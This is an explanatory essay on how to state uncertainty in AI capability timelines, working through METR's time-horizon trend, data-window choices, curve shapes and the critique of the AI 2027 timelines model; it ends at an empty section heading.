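# Uncertainty in AI capability timelines: does extrapolating a single path overstate confidence?

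## What a capability timeline claims, and three kinds of uncertainty

A capability timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a stated level of ability, called the milestone. The milestone may be narrow, such as writing software without human help, or as broad as doing every job that people do. Some forecasters name a single year, while others give a probability distribution, which spreads the chance of arrival over many years. Researchers collect such forecasts in surveys, the website Metaculus pools its users' estimates, and a few small groups build mathematical models that extrapolate past progress.

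The predicted dates have changed a great deal, and recently they have moved earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who once thought the most extreme dangers of AI were perhaps a decade away now talk about the next few years, and many premises of their arguments are still disputed.

A common way to make a timeline is to fit one curve to one measure of past progress, extend it, and read off the date at which it crosses the milestone. This method, called single-path extrapolation, assumes that whatever drove progress so far (money, chips, researchers, the rules that companies work under) will continue to drive it. One criticism of such forecasts is that they overstate confidence. Whether that criticism is fair depends first on what a timeline claims.

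### Dates inside a distribution

Several dates from a probability distribution over arrival dates could appear in a headline. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile (a 10% chance of arrival by then) to the 90th (a 90% chance).

These can lie far apart. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He forecast when an AI system would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. These numbers are far apart because arrival cannot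 come earlier than today but can come decades late, which gives the curve a long tail on the right. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Reporting only "2030" would leave out most of this information. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.

Confusing the mode with the median has already led readers to misread a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scenario of superhuman AI, and many readers took the title for the predicted date. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had mentioned at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Ord expected that people would still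 dismiss the forecasters if 2027 was uneventful, because so much of the press had reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

### Why published dates are often not comparable

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts shows how much forecasts can depend on wording. As Convergence Analysis describes the survey's two milestones, high-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Anyone who expects the first should expect the second at about the same time, but the median answers were 2047 and 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the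 research organisation RAND. Convergence Analysis suspects that some respondents took "automation" to mean the actual spread of machines through the economy, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility.

Because that confusion is common, Sarma and colleagues separate three events: the first system with a given capability exists, businesses use it widely, and its effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable. These events can be decades apart. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, though software can spread much faster than electric motors did. If a computer scientist expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that matches people across most kinds of work) by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs before 2045, they may both be right.

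Narrower thresholds remove some of the vagueness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

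A timeline should be reported with the date it was issued, because forecasts made at different times may rest on different evidence. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, he and his co-authors all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Without their dates of issue, the two forecasts appear to put the harder milestone first. They differ because new evidence came in between, above all an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

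Remarks by company leaders are even harder to interpret. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of AGI in five to ten years. In 2026 he spoke of two to three years, which Tom's Guide reported under the headline *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The phrase "could arrive by" is as consistent with a probability of 20% as with one of 70%.

### Parameter, structural and path uncertainty

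Suppose that two forecasters agree on the milestone and both give full distributions. They can still be unsure about three different things.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model, assuming the model's form is correct. If an ability has to double five more times to reach the milestone, it will get there in 20 months if the doubling time is four months, and in 30 months if it is six. More or better data usually reduce this uncertainty.

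Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model. Growth that has looked exponential so far may continue, speed up or level off. A curve that later flattens can look so much like an exponential early on that the early data can't be used to tell them apart. If the curve flattens below the milestone, capability never reaches it.

Path uncertainty is doubt about which course development will take, including what companies, governments and the public will choose to do. If the leading companies agreed to train no larger systems for two years, a forecaster who had the growth rate and the form of the curve right would still get the date wrong.

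All three kinds of uncertainty appear in the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues. Their simplest method gives a central date of July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty. Their other methods, which differ in form, give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, though not all of that spread is structural, since the methods also use different data. They handle path uncertainty by making the forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

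Forecasters do not always state such conditions clearly. In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of its authors were assuming there would be none. They settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The line between the second and third kinds of uncertainty is blurry. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that current trends in investment and improvement will continue, but they list a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation as things that might end them. A plateau concerns structure, while backlash and regulation concern the path. A shortage of computing power could be either, depending on whether it results from physical limits or trade policy.

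### Calibration, overconfidence and bias

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. Because even these intervals miss one time in five, testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which don't exist for AGI.

A forecast is overconfident if its intervals are too narrow, and biased if its dates are systematically too early or too late. Suppose a forecaster gives ten 80% intervals and five outcomes fall outside them, some before the interval and some after. Wider intervals would fix this. If another forecaster also misses five times, but always because the event came sooner than the interval allowed, the first remedy is to move the dates earlier. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the direction of the misses as well as their number.

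Much of the current argument about AI forecasts is about bias, with some writers claiming that forecasts are too low and others that they are too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that nearly everyone, himself included, had expected too little, though company leaders had expected slightly too much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of real-world tasks that AI can complete. Either could be right about the direction of error without showing that anyone's 80% interval was too narrow.

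In practice, one correction often addresses both overconfidence and bias. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project found that the group's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The change puts more probability on late dates, which addresses overconfidence, but it also moves the middle of the distribution later, which corrects for bias. Halstead said that unknown factors should make the median later.

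### How several paths widen the band

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how doubt about the path adds to doubt along each path. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean; its square root, the standard deviation, is in years. The law of total variance states that the total variance of the arrival date is the average variance within each path plus the variance between the paths' mean dates. With T for the arrival date and P for the path:

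Var(T) = E[Var(T | P)] + Var(E[T | P])

E stands for a probability-weighted average, and the upright bar means "given".

Suppose, as an invented case, that there are two paths. The first has a probability of 0.7, with a mean arrival date of 2029 and a standard deviation of 2 years. The second has a probability of 0.3, with a mean of 2037 and a standard deviation of 4 years.

- Within the paths: 0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × 4² = 2.8 + 4.8 = 7.6.
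- Between the paths: the overall mean is 0.7 × 2029 + 0.3 × 2037 = 2031.4. The path means lie 2.4 years before it and 5.6 years after it, so this part is 0.7 × 2.4² + 0.3 × 5.6² ≈ 13.4.
- Total: about 21.0, and the standard deviation is about 4.6 years.

A forecaster who followed only the likelier path would have reported a standard deviation of 2 years. Nearly two thirds of the total variance comes from the gap between the paths, which a more careful estimate of the first path's growth rate would not reveal. If the dates on each path follow a bell curve, the 80% interval for the first path alone runs from about 2026.4 to 2031.6, but the milestone has only about a 58% chance of arriving in that interval.

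The mean has also moved, from 2029 to 2031.4. Leaving out a slower path therefore makes the forecast too early as well as too narrow, and leaving out a faster one would bias it late. If the milestone might never arrive, the variance has no finite value, but a median or a 10th percentile may still exist, which is why AI forecasters mostly quote percentiles.

### The charge of overconfidence as an argument

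The charge can now be put in four premises and a conclusion.

1. The forecast follows one path.
2. Its band covers only variation on that path.
3. Other paths have real probability.
4. Those paths lead to materially different dates.

So the band is too narrow.

Any of the premises can be false. The first is false when a forecast already mixes several models. In its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project weighted three ways of setting the requirement for an Automated Coder: how much AI speeds up programmers, company revenue, and time horizon. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability. But all three methods feed into the same larger model, so they may amount to fewer than three separate paths.

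One objection to the second premise is that forecasters widen their intervals by judgement after running the model, as Halstead did. Ord's 80% interval in the Forethought essay runs from 3 to 100 years, and an interval that wide very likely covers more than one path. But outsiders can rarely tell which paths such a judgement was meant to cover.

People's views on the third premise depend on how they see technology in general. Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology follows its own course and society largely adapts, so alternatives to the present path are mostly imaginary. The blogger thezvi, by contrast, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* as though companies or governments could act collectively to limit the pace, which would lengthen timelines. The probability given to the slower path matters a good deal. At 0.05, the overall standard deviation in the example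 above falls from 4.6 years to about 2.8.

A similar drop follows if the fourth premise fails. If the weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3 but the mean dates are one year apart instead of eight, the standard deviation is again about 2.8 years, and almost none of the variance comes from the difference between the paths. Paths also need time to separate. Ord remarks that if transformative AI came in 2028, the American president and the leading companies would probably still be the same, while by 2035 the companies, the core technology and the supply of chips could all be different. Differences between paths therefore affect a forecast for next year less than a forecast for the 2030s, unless somebody halts development outright.

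Besides the four premises, the argument requires that the band be right for its own path. A forecaster who overstates the uncertainty about growth rates may, by luck, produce a band wide enough to cover the other paths too. The conclusion also applies only to a band presented as unconditional. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a pause in 2027 delayed the Superhuman AI Researcher by five years, that would not show their band to be too narrow, though anyone who had repeated the date without the condition would have been wrong.

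## Extending one trend line: the time horizon example

Many recent forecasts rely on a METR chart that plots the time horizon of each leading AI model against its release date. The time horizon axis is logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same height, and the points lie close to a straight line. Extending that line to a horizon of a month or a year of human work is a very simple single-path extrapolation. METR has also published its data and methods in enough detail for readers to see which uncertainties its error bars cover.

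### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

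METR first assigns each task a length. It hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and timed them. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody attempted or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

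p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses h and β separately for each AI model to fit the curve as closely as possible to the results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and β at 1, the AI has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

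A four-hour horizon means that an AI is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, though the AI usually finishes much sooner. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

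### From horizons to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using leading models from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, the earliest model, to 110 minutes for o3, one of the latest. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The extended line reached 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

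The interval comes from a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by redrawing the data at random. Each round draws families of related tasks, so that some families come up twice and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. The whole calculation is then repeated on the redrawn data. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval therefore covers chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the AI's attempts.

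Every round uses the same AI models, the same years and the assumption of a straight line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics, extends METR's trend to time horizons of a work month and a work year. It resamples the models instead of the tasks, so its bands omit the uncertainty about METR's tasks. Each method captures part of the parameter uncertainty, and neither allows for a future change in the trend.

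The slope is more certain than any single horizon. All the models attempt the same tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy, every horizon rises together and the slope stays roughly the same. Kwa and colleagues argued that even measurements wrong by a factor of ten would still imply that AI systems will do days or weeks of software work within a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which at 207 days each shifts the dates by less than two years.

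### What the choice of data window does

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks. The doubling time was about 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days using data since 2023, and 89 days using data since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours and makes a convenient starting point. A work month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.8 is about 13.9. A work year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Multiplying the number of doublings by each doubling time gives these dates:

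| Data used | Doubling time | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The dates for the work month span 13 months, and those for the work year span 26 months because the work year is almost twice as many doublings away.

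METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. METR gave no interval for the doubling time since 2024. If the 2023 interval captured all the uncertainty, the time horizon would reach a work month between March and October 2027. But the doubling times from the other two windows both lie outside that interval. A forecaster who fitted the data since 2023 and published the bootstrap result would have reported a band of about seven months, even though fitting from another reasonable starting year puts the central date outside it. The criticism that a band covers only variation on its own path is therefore correct in this case.

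The best window depends on whether growth really sped up. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. But part of the apparent acceleration came from METR changing its tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

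Results on long tasks are also in doubt because METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a METR post (2026) on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa relayed a colleague's warning that a consistent error in such estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The same doubt applies to the jump to 12 hours in early 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the jump was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

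### The uncertain starting point

The 12-hour figure has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this wide range to a test that leading models have nearly exhausted. The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart. With a doubling time of four months, the trend line reaches the work month in July 2026 if it starts from 66 hours and in October 2027 if it starts from 5.3 hours.

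More capable models made this problem worse. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in May, was 8.5 to 55 hours. That spans 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months at a four-month doubling time. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The longest task takes no more than 30 hours, and a work month is more than five times as long.

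Small choices in the analysis also matter near the edge of the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the logistic curves. A penalty on large values of β had made the curves too shallow, and for a strong model a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR also tested how other reasonable choices would affect Opus 4.6's horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks reduced it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Allowing for noise in the human times lowered it by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR was very unsure of that correction. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallower.

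Most of these alternatives stay inside METR's wide interval, but nearly all of them lower the 50% horizon. They are therefore better evidence that the estimate is biased upward than that the interval is too narrow. The effect on dates is moderate. If the horizon starts at 7 hours 11 minutes, it takes 4.5 doublings instead of 3.8 to reach one work month, a delay of about three months at 131 days per doubling.

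### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Under that assumption, moving from 3 minutes to 30 is as large an advance as moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The simpler of their two models is:

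log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

The number α is the ability of one AI system, while β is the same for all of them. The function f converts human time into difficulty. If f is a straight line, the formula is a version of METR's. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls, and found that it is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A typical half-hour task in this set is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. With only a small gain in ability, a system can cross that range, which is almost four doublings on METR's chart.

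To check that the added flexibility was not just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models had lower average error than a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the flexible and straight-line fits are nearly the same, so the finding barely changes the recent points from which forecasters extend the line.

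Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the observed exponential growth. Neither they nor METR used release dates to fit their curves, so the method does not assume the trend over time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability, α, the values were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart may therefore record improving ability well even if "human time" is the wrong label for its vertical axis.

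Their result matters more for forecasts beyond the longest tasks. They see no reason to expect the straight-line relationship to hold for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises between 30 hours and the 167-hour work month, steadily improving models will reach the work month sooner than the line implies. If difficulty rises steeply, they will reach it later. The bootstrap can't include this uncertainty because there are no tasks of that length to resample.

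### A scale built from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measure progress without using human time. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, each cover a narrow range of ability and soon become too easy. Ho and colleagues placed 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit allows comparisons even between two models that have none in common. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and regularly updates its data.

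On the original scale, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and extending that rate for three more years gave a score of around 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues used models with both a score and a METR measurement to derive a conversion, in which the time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58) and C is the score. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

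These appear to be full weeks of 168 hours. GPT-5 scored 2.65. Adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year and converting the results to time horizons gives about 440 and 5,000 hours, which match 2.6 and 30 weeks only if nights and weekends count. Seventeen such weeks are about 17 months of working time. The calculation also suggests that the interval covers only uncertainty about the growth rate. The conversion from scores to horizons is also imperfect, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be an exact fit), and including that error would widen the interval.

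Extending METR's trend from 12 hours in February 2026 to the same date gives about 370 hours with the 196-day doubling time, 2,100 hours with 131 days and 24,000 hours with 89 days. The middle value is close to Ho and colleagues' central forecast of roughly 2,900 hours, but the highest is almost five times their upper limit.

Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have given slightly low predictions for the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just then. A search for a break in the trend found one in April 2024, when growth rose from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Such a break would favour the shorter data windows. However, the same procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none.

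The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of years. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which summarizes METR's recent work on Anthropic, reports an estimate that the speed of progress doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. The case for acceleration depends on unreleased models. Thezvi accepts that, with only public models, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. Outsiders can't examine most of the basis for the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

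### Checking the line against later results

One advantage of a simple trend is that readers can see which tasks, years and models went into it, change one of them and recalculate the date. Kwa defends the paper by saying that it was meant to estimate the slope and roughly when a one-month horizon would arrive, and that the exact horizon of any one model matters little for this. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, though Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential.

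A published forecast based on a simple trend can also miss. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a leading time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for a possible acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

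METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

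If a work week means 40 hours, these figures give a rough check of the three windows. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon reaches 40 hours in July 2026 with the 89-day doubling time, in September 2026 with the 131-day one and in January 2027 with the 196-day one. Astra therefore falls almost exactly on the line fitted to data since 2023, while the long-run line was about four months late. The comparison is loose because the new set of tasks differs from the old one and the figures are second-hand. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September, it reaches a work month in April 2027 and a work year in May 2028.

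The trend holds best on tasks whose results a program can check. For the November update, METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Measurements inside companies also give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50% time horizon of only a few hours of human work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

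The gap in growth is less clear than the gap in level. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the task length they could manage at that fairly low success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that, at 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predict.

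A forecast about month-long projects depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Kwa notes that most tasks that take people months require collaboration, whereas METR's original tasks were all self-contained. None involved repeated exchanges with a person, so results on them could not show whether an AI with a horizon of several years would need a manager's feedback or could do the whole job alone.

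## Choosing the shape of the curve: the AI Futures models

METR's trend line assumes that every doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Other curves fit the same measurements almost as well but give very different dates. Since 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have built models that allow growth to speed up, and they have argued at length with critics about whether the evidence supports this.

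### Three curves from the same starting point

Let H₀ be the starting time horizon, T the first doubling time in months, and H(t) the time horizon t months later. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes T:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

Many curves grow faster than this. In the one behind *AI 2027*, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed fraction, a. The doublings take T, then T(1 − a), then T(1 − a)², and so on. Adding these up and solving for H gives:

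H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T/a. Some faster-than-exponential curves stay finite at every date, such as the first formula with a small t² term added to its exponent.

A curve that levels off has a ceiling, L. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

H(t) = L / (1 + (L/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))

While H is far below L, this is nearly identical to the exponential.

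In the table below, all three curves start at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. These are the central settings of the 2025 model, which used the 80% time horizon and set *a* to 10%. The 10-hour ceiling is an arbitrary example.

| Months from start | Levelling off at 10 hours | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
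| 24 | 5.1 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 8.7 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 48 | 9.8 hours | 406 hours | infinite since month 45 |

After a year, the curves differ by much less than METR's error bars for recent models, but after three years their values range from about one working day to five working years.

Later data have not settled which shape is right. A chart that Naam reproduces shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is above all three curves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 15 minutes a little over a year earlier. But this 16-fold rise is four doublings, which also fits a plain exponential with a doubling time of about three and a half months, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

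Since the data are not enough to determine the curve's shape, forecasters rely on arguments about what drives progress. Lifland and colleagues treat steady exponential growth as a reasonable default for many measures of AI, but they have two reasons to expect faster growth. One is that AI speeds up AI research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. The other is that very long tasks may need few skills beyond those for moderately long ones. Lifland thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, though he is less sure about the range between a week and ten weeks.

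The arguments for levelling off concern limits on compute, data or method. Companies may be unable to keep adding computing power at the present rate, there are fewer examples of year-long projects than of hour-long ones, and a new training method may give one large gain and then little more. The AI Futures Project expects compute and human labour to grow more slowly in later years, which would slow progress but need not create a ceiling.

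### The 2025 model and titotal's critique

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a milestone somewhat harder than the later Automated Coder. Its simpler version extended METR's 80% horizon to a threshold that each forecaster chose. Lifland chose ten years of human work, and a co-forecaster chose a month and a half. The program drew most other numbers at random from ranges, repeated the calculation many times, and shortened the resulting timelines to allow for AI's help with research. Lifland gave the accelerating curve a 45% chance and divided the rest between exponential and slower-than-exponential growth.

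The team preferred a longer version that began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research. It then extended the time horizon to a lower threshold and added estimated times for the remaining obstacles, such as the complexity of real engineering projects. At the central settings, the extension took about 18 months and the obstacles about 24. The forecasters' direct estimates therefore accounted for more than half of the time after the RE-Bench date.

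In mid-2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique based on the model's code. The critique focused mainly on the accelerating curve. The program treated the 10% shortening as exactly known, although few numbers affected the result more. Only one of the team's arguments, that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, supported a curve that becomes infinite, and the team doubted that argument.

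The curve also depends very little on its starting value. With the settings in the table, it reaches ten work years (20,000 hours) after 37 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay this by only eight months, whereas it would delay an exponential by more than 13 years. When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the team's own program, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. A forecast based on METR's measurements should change much more when those measurements change by a factor of 60 billion. The infinite value is a smaller problem because, as titotal accepted, the formula could still be a fair approximation over a short period.

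Another test was to run the model backwards. Its equation for AI's help with research implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance added only 3% to 30% to algorithmic progress in that period.

The graph on the *AI 2027* website caused a separate dispute. Its caption stated that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The curve did not come from the model, and Lifland told titotal that it was only supposed to give a rough sense of the model. But Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, had presented the curve as *AI 2027*'s prediction, and Kokotajlo had cited a new AI model's result, which fell close to the curve, as weak evidence for the forecast.

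To show how little the data constrained the shape, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 points. Both fit almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. In a further comparison of six curves, each supported by some plausible argument, the dates for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to ten years away, and one curve never reached it.

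The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, conceded that the graph did not represent a typical run of the model. He dropped one argument for acceleration, which rested on companies releasing their models sooner after training. He agreed that the choice of accelerating function was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally the model would include uncertainty about it. He added that even the "exponential" case speeds up once AI's help with research is included, which the write-up had not made clear.

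The team had published a logistic fit to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted ceiling was about 0.5, close to what AI systems had already scored. Lifland saw no reason to give that fit any weight, because reference solutions score 1.0. His objection is sound, but it means that the ceiling came from outside knowledge rather than from the scores.

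Lifland still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and put the chance above 10% even without any built-in acceleration. He defended the model as the least bad one available and argued that publishing its assumptions lets other people criticise them. An updated version treated the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last as uncertain. Its medians for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, with a chance of roughly 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. Lifland at first wrote that the critique would not move the team's overall median much, then edited his reply to call a significant change plausible. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

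The critique is stronger on overconfidence than on bias. Fixing the starting value and the rate of acceleration made the model's band too narrow by the team's own standards, and the update partly corrected this. Most of titotal's alternative curves gave later dates, but titotal endorsed none of them. Lifland had also never treated the model's output as his own forecast. His median was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain errors he had not found.

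### The AI Futures Model

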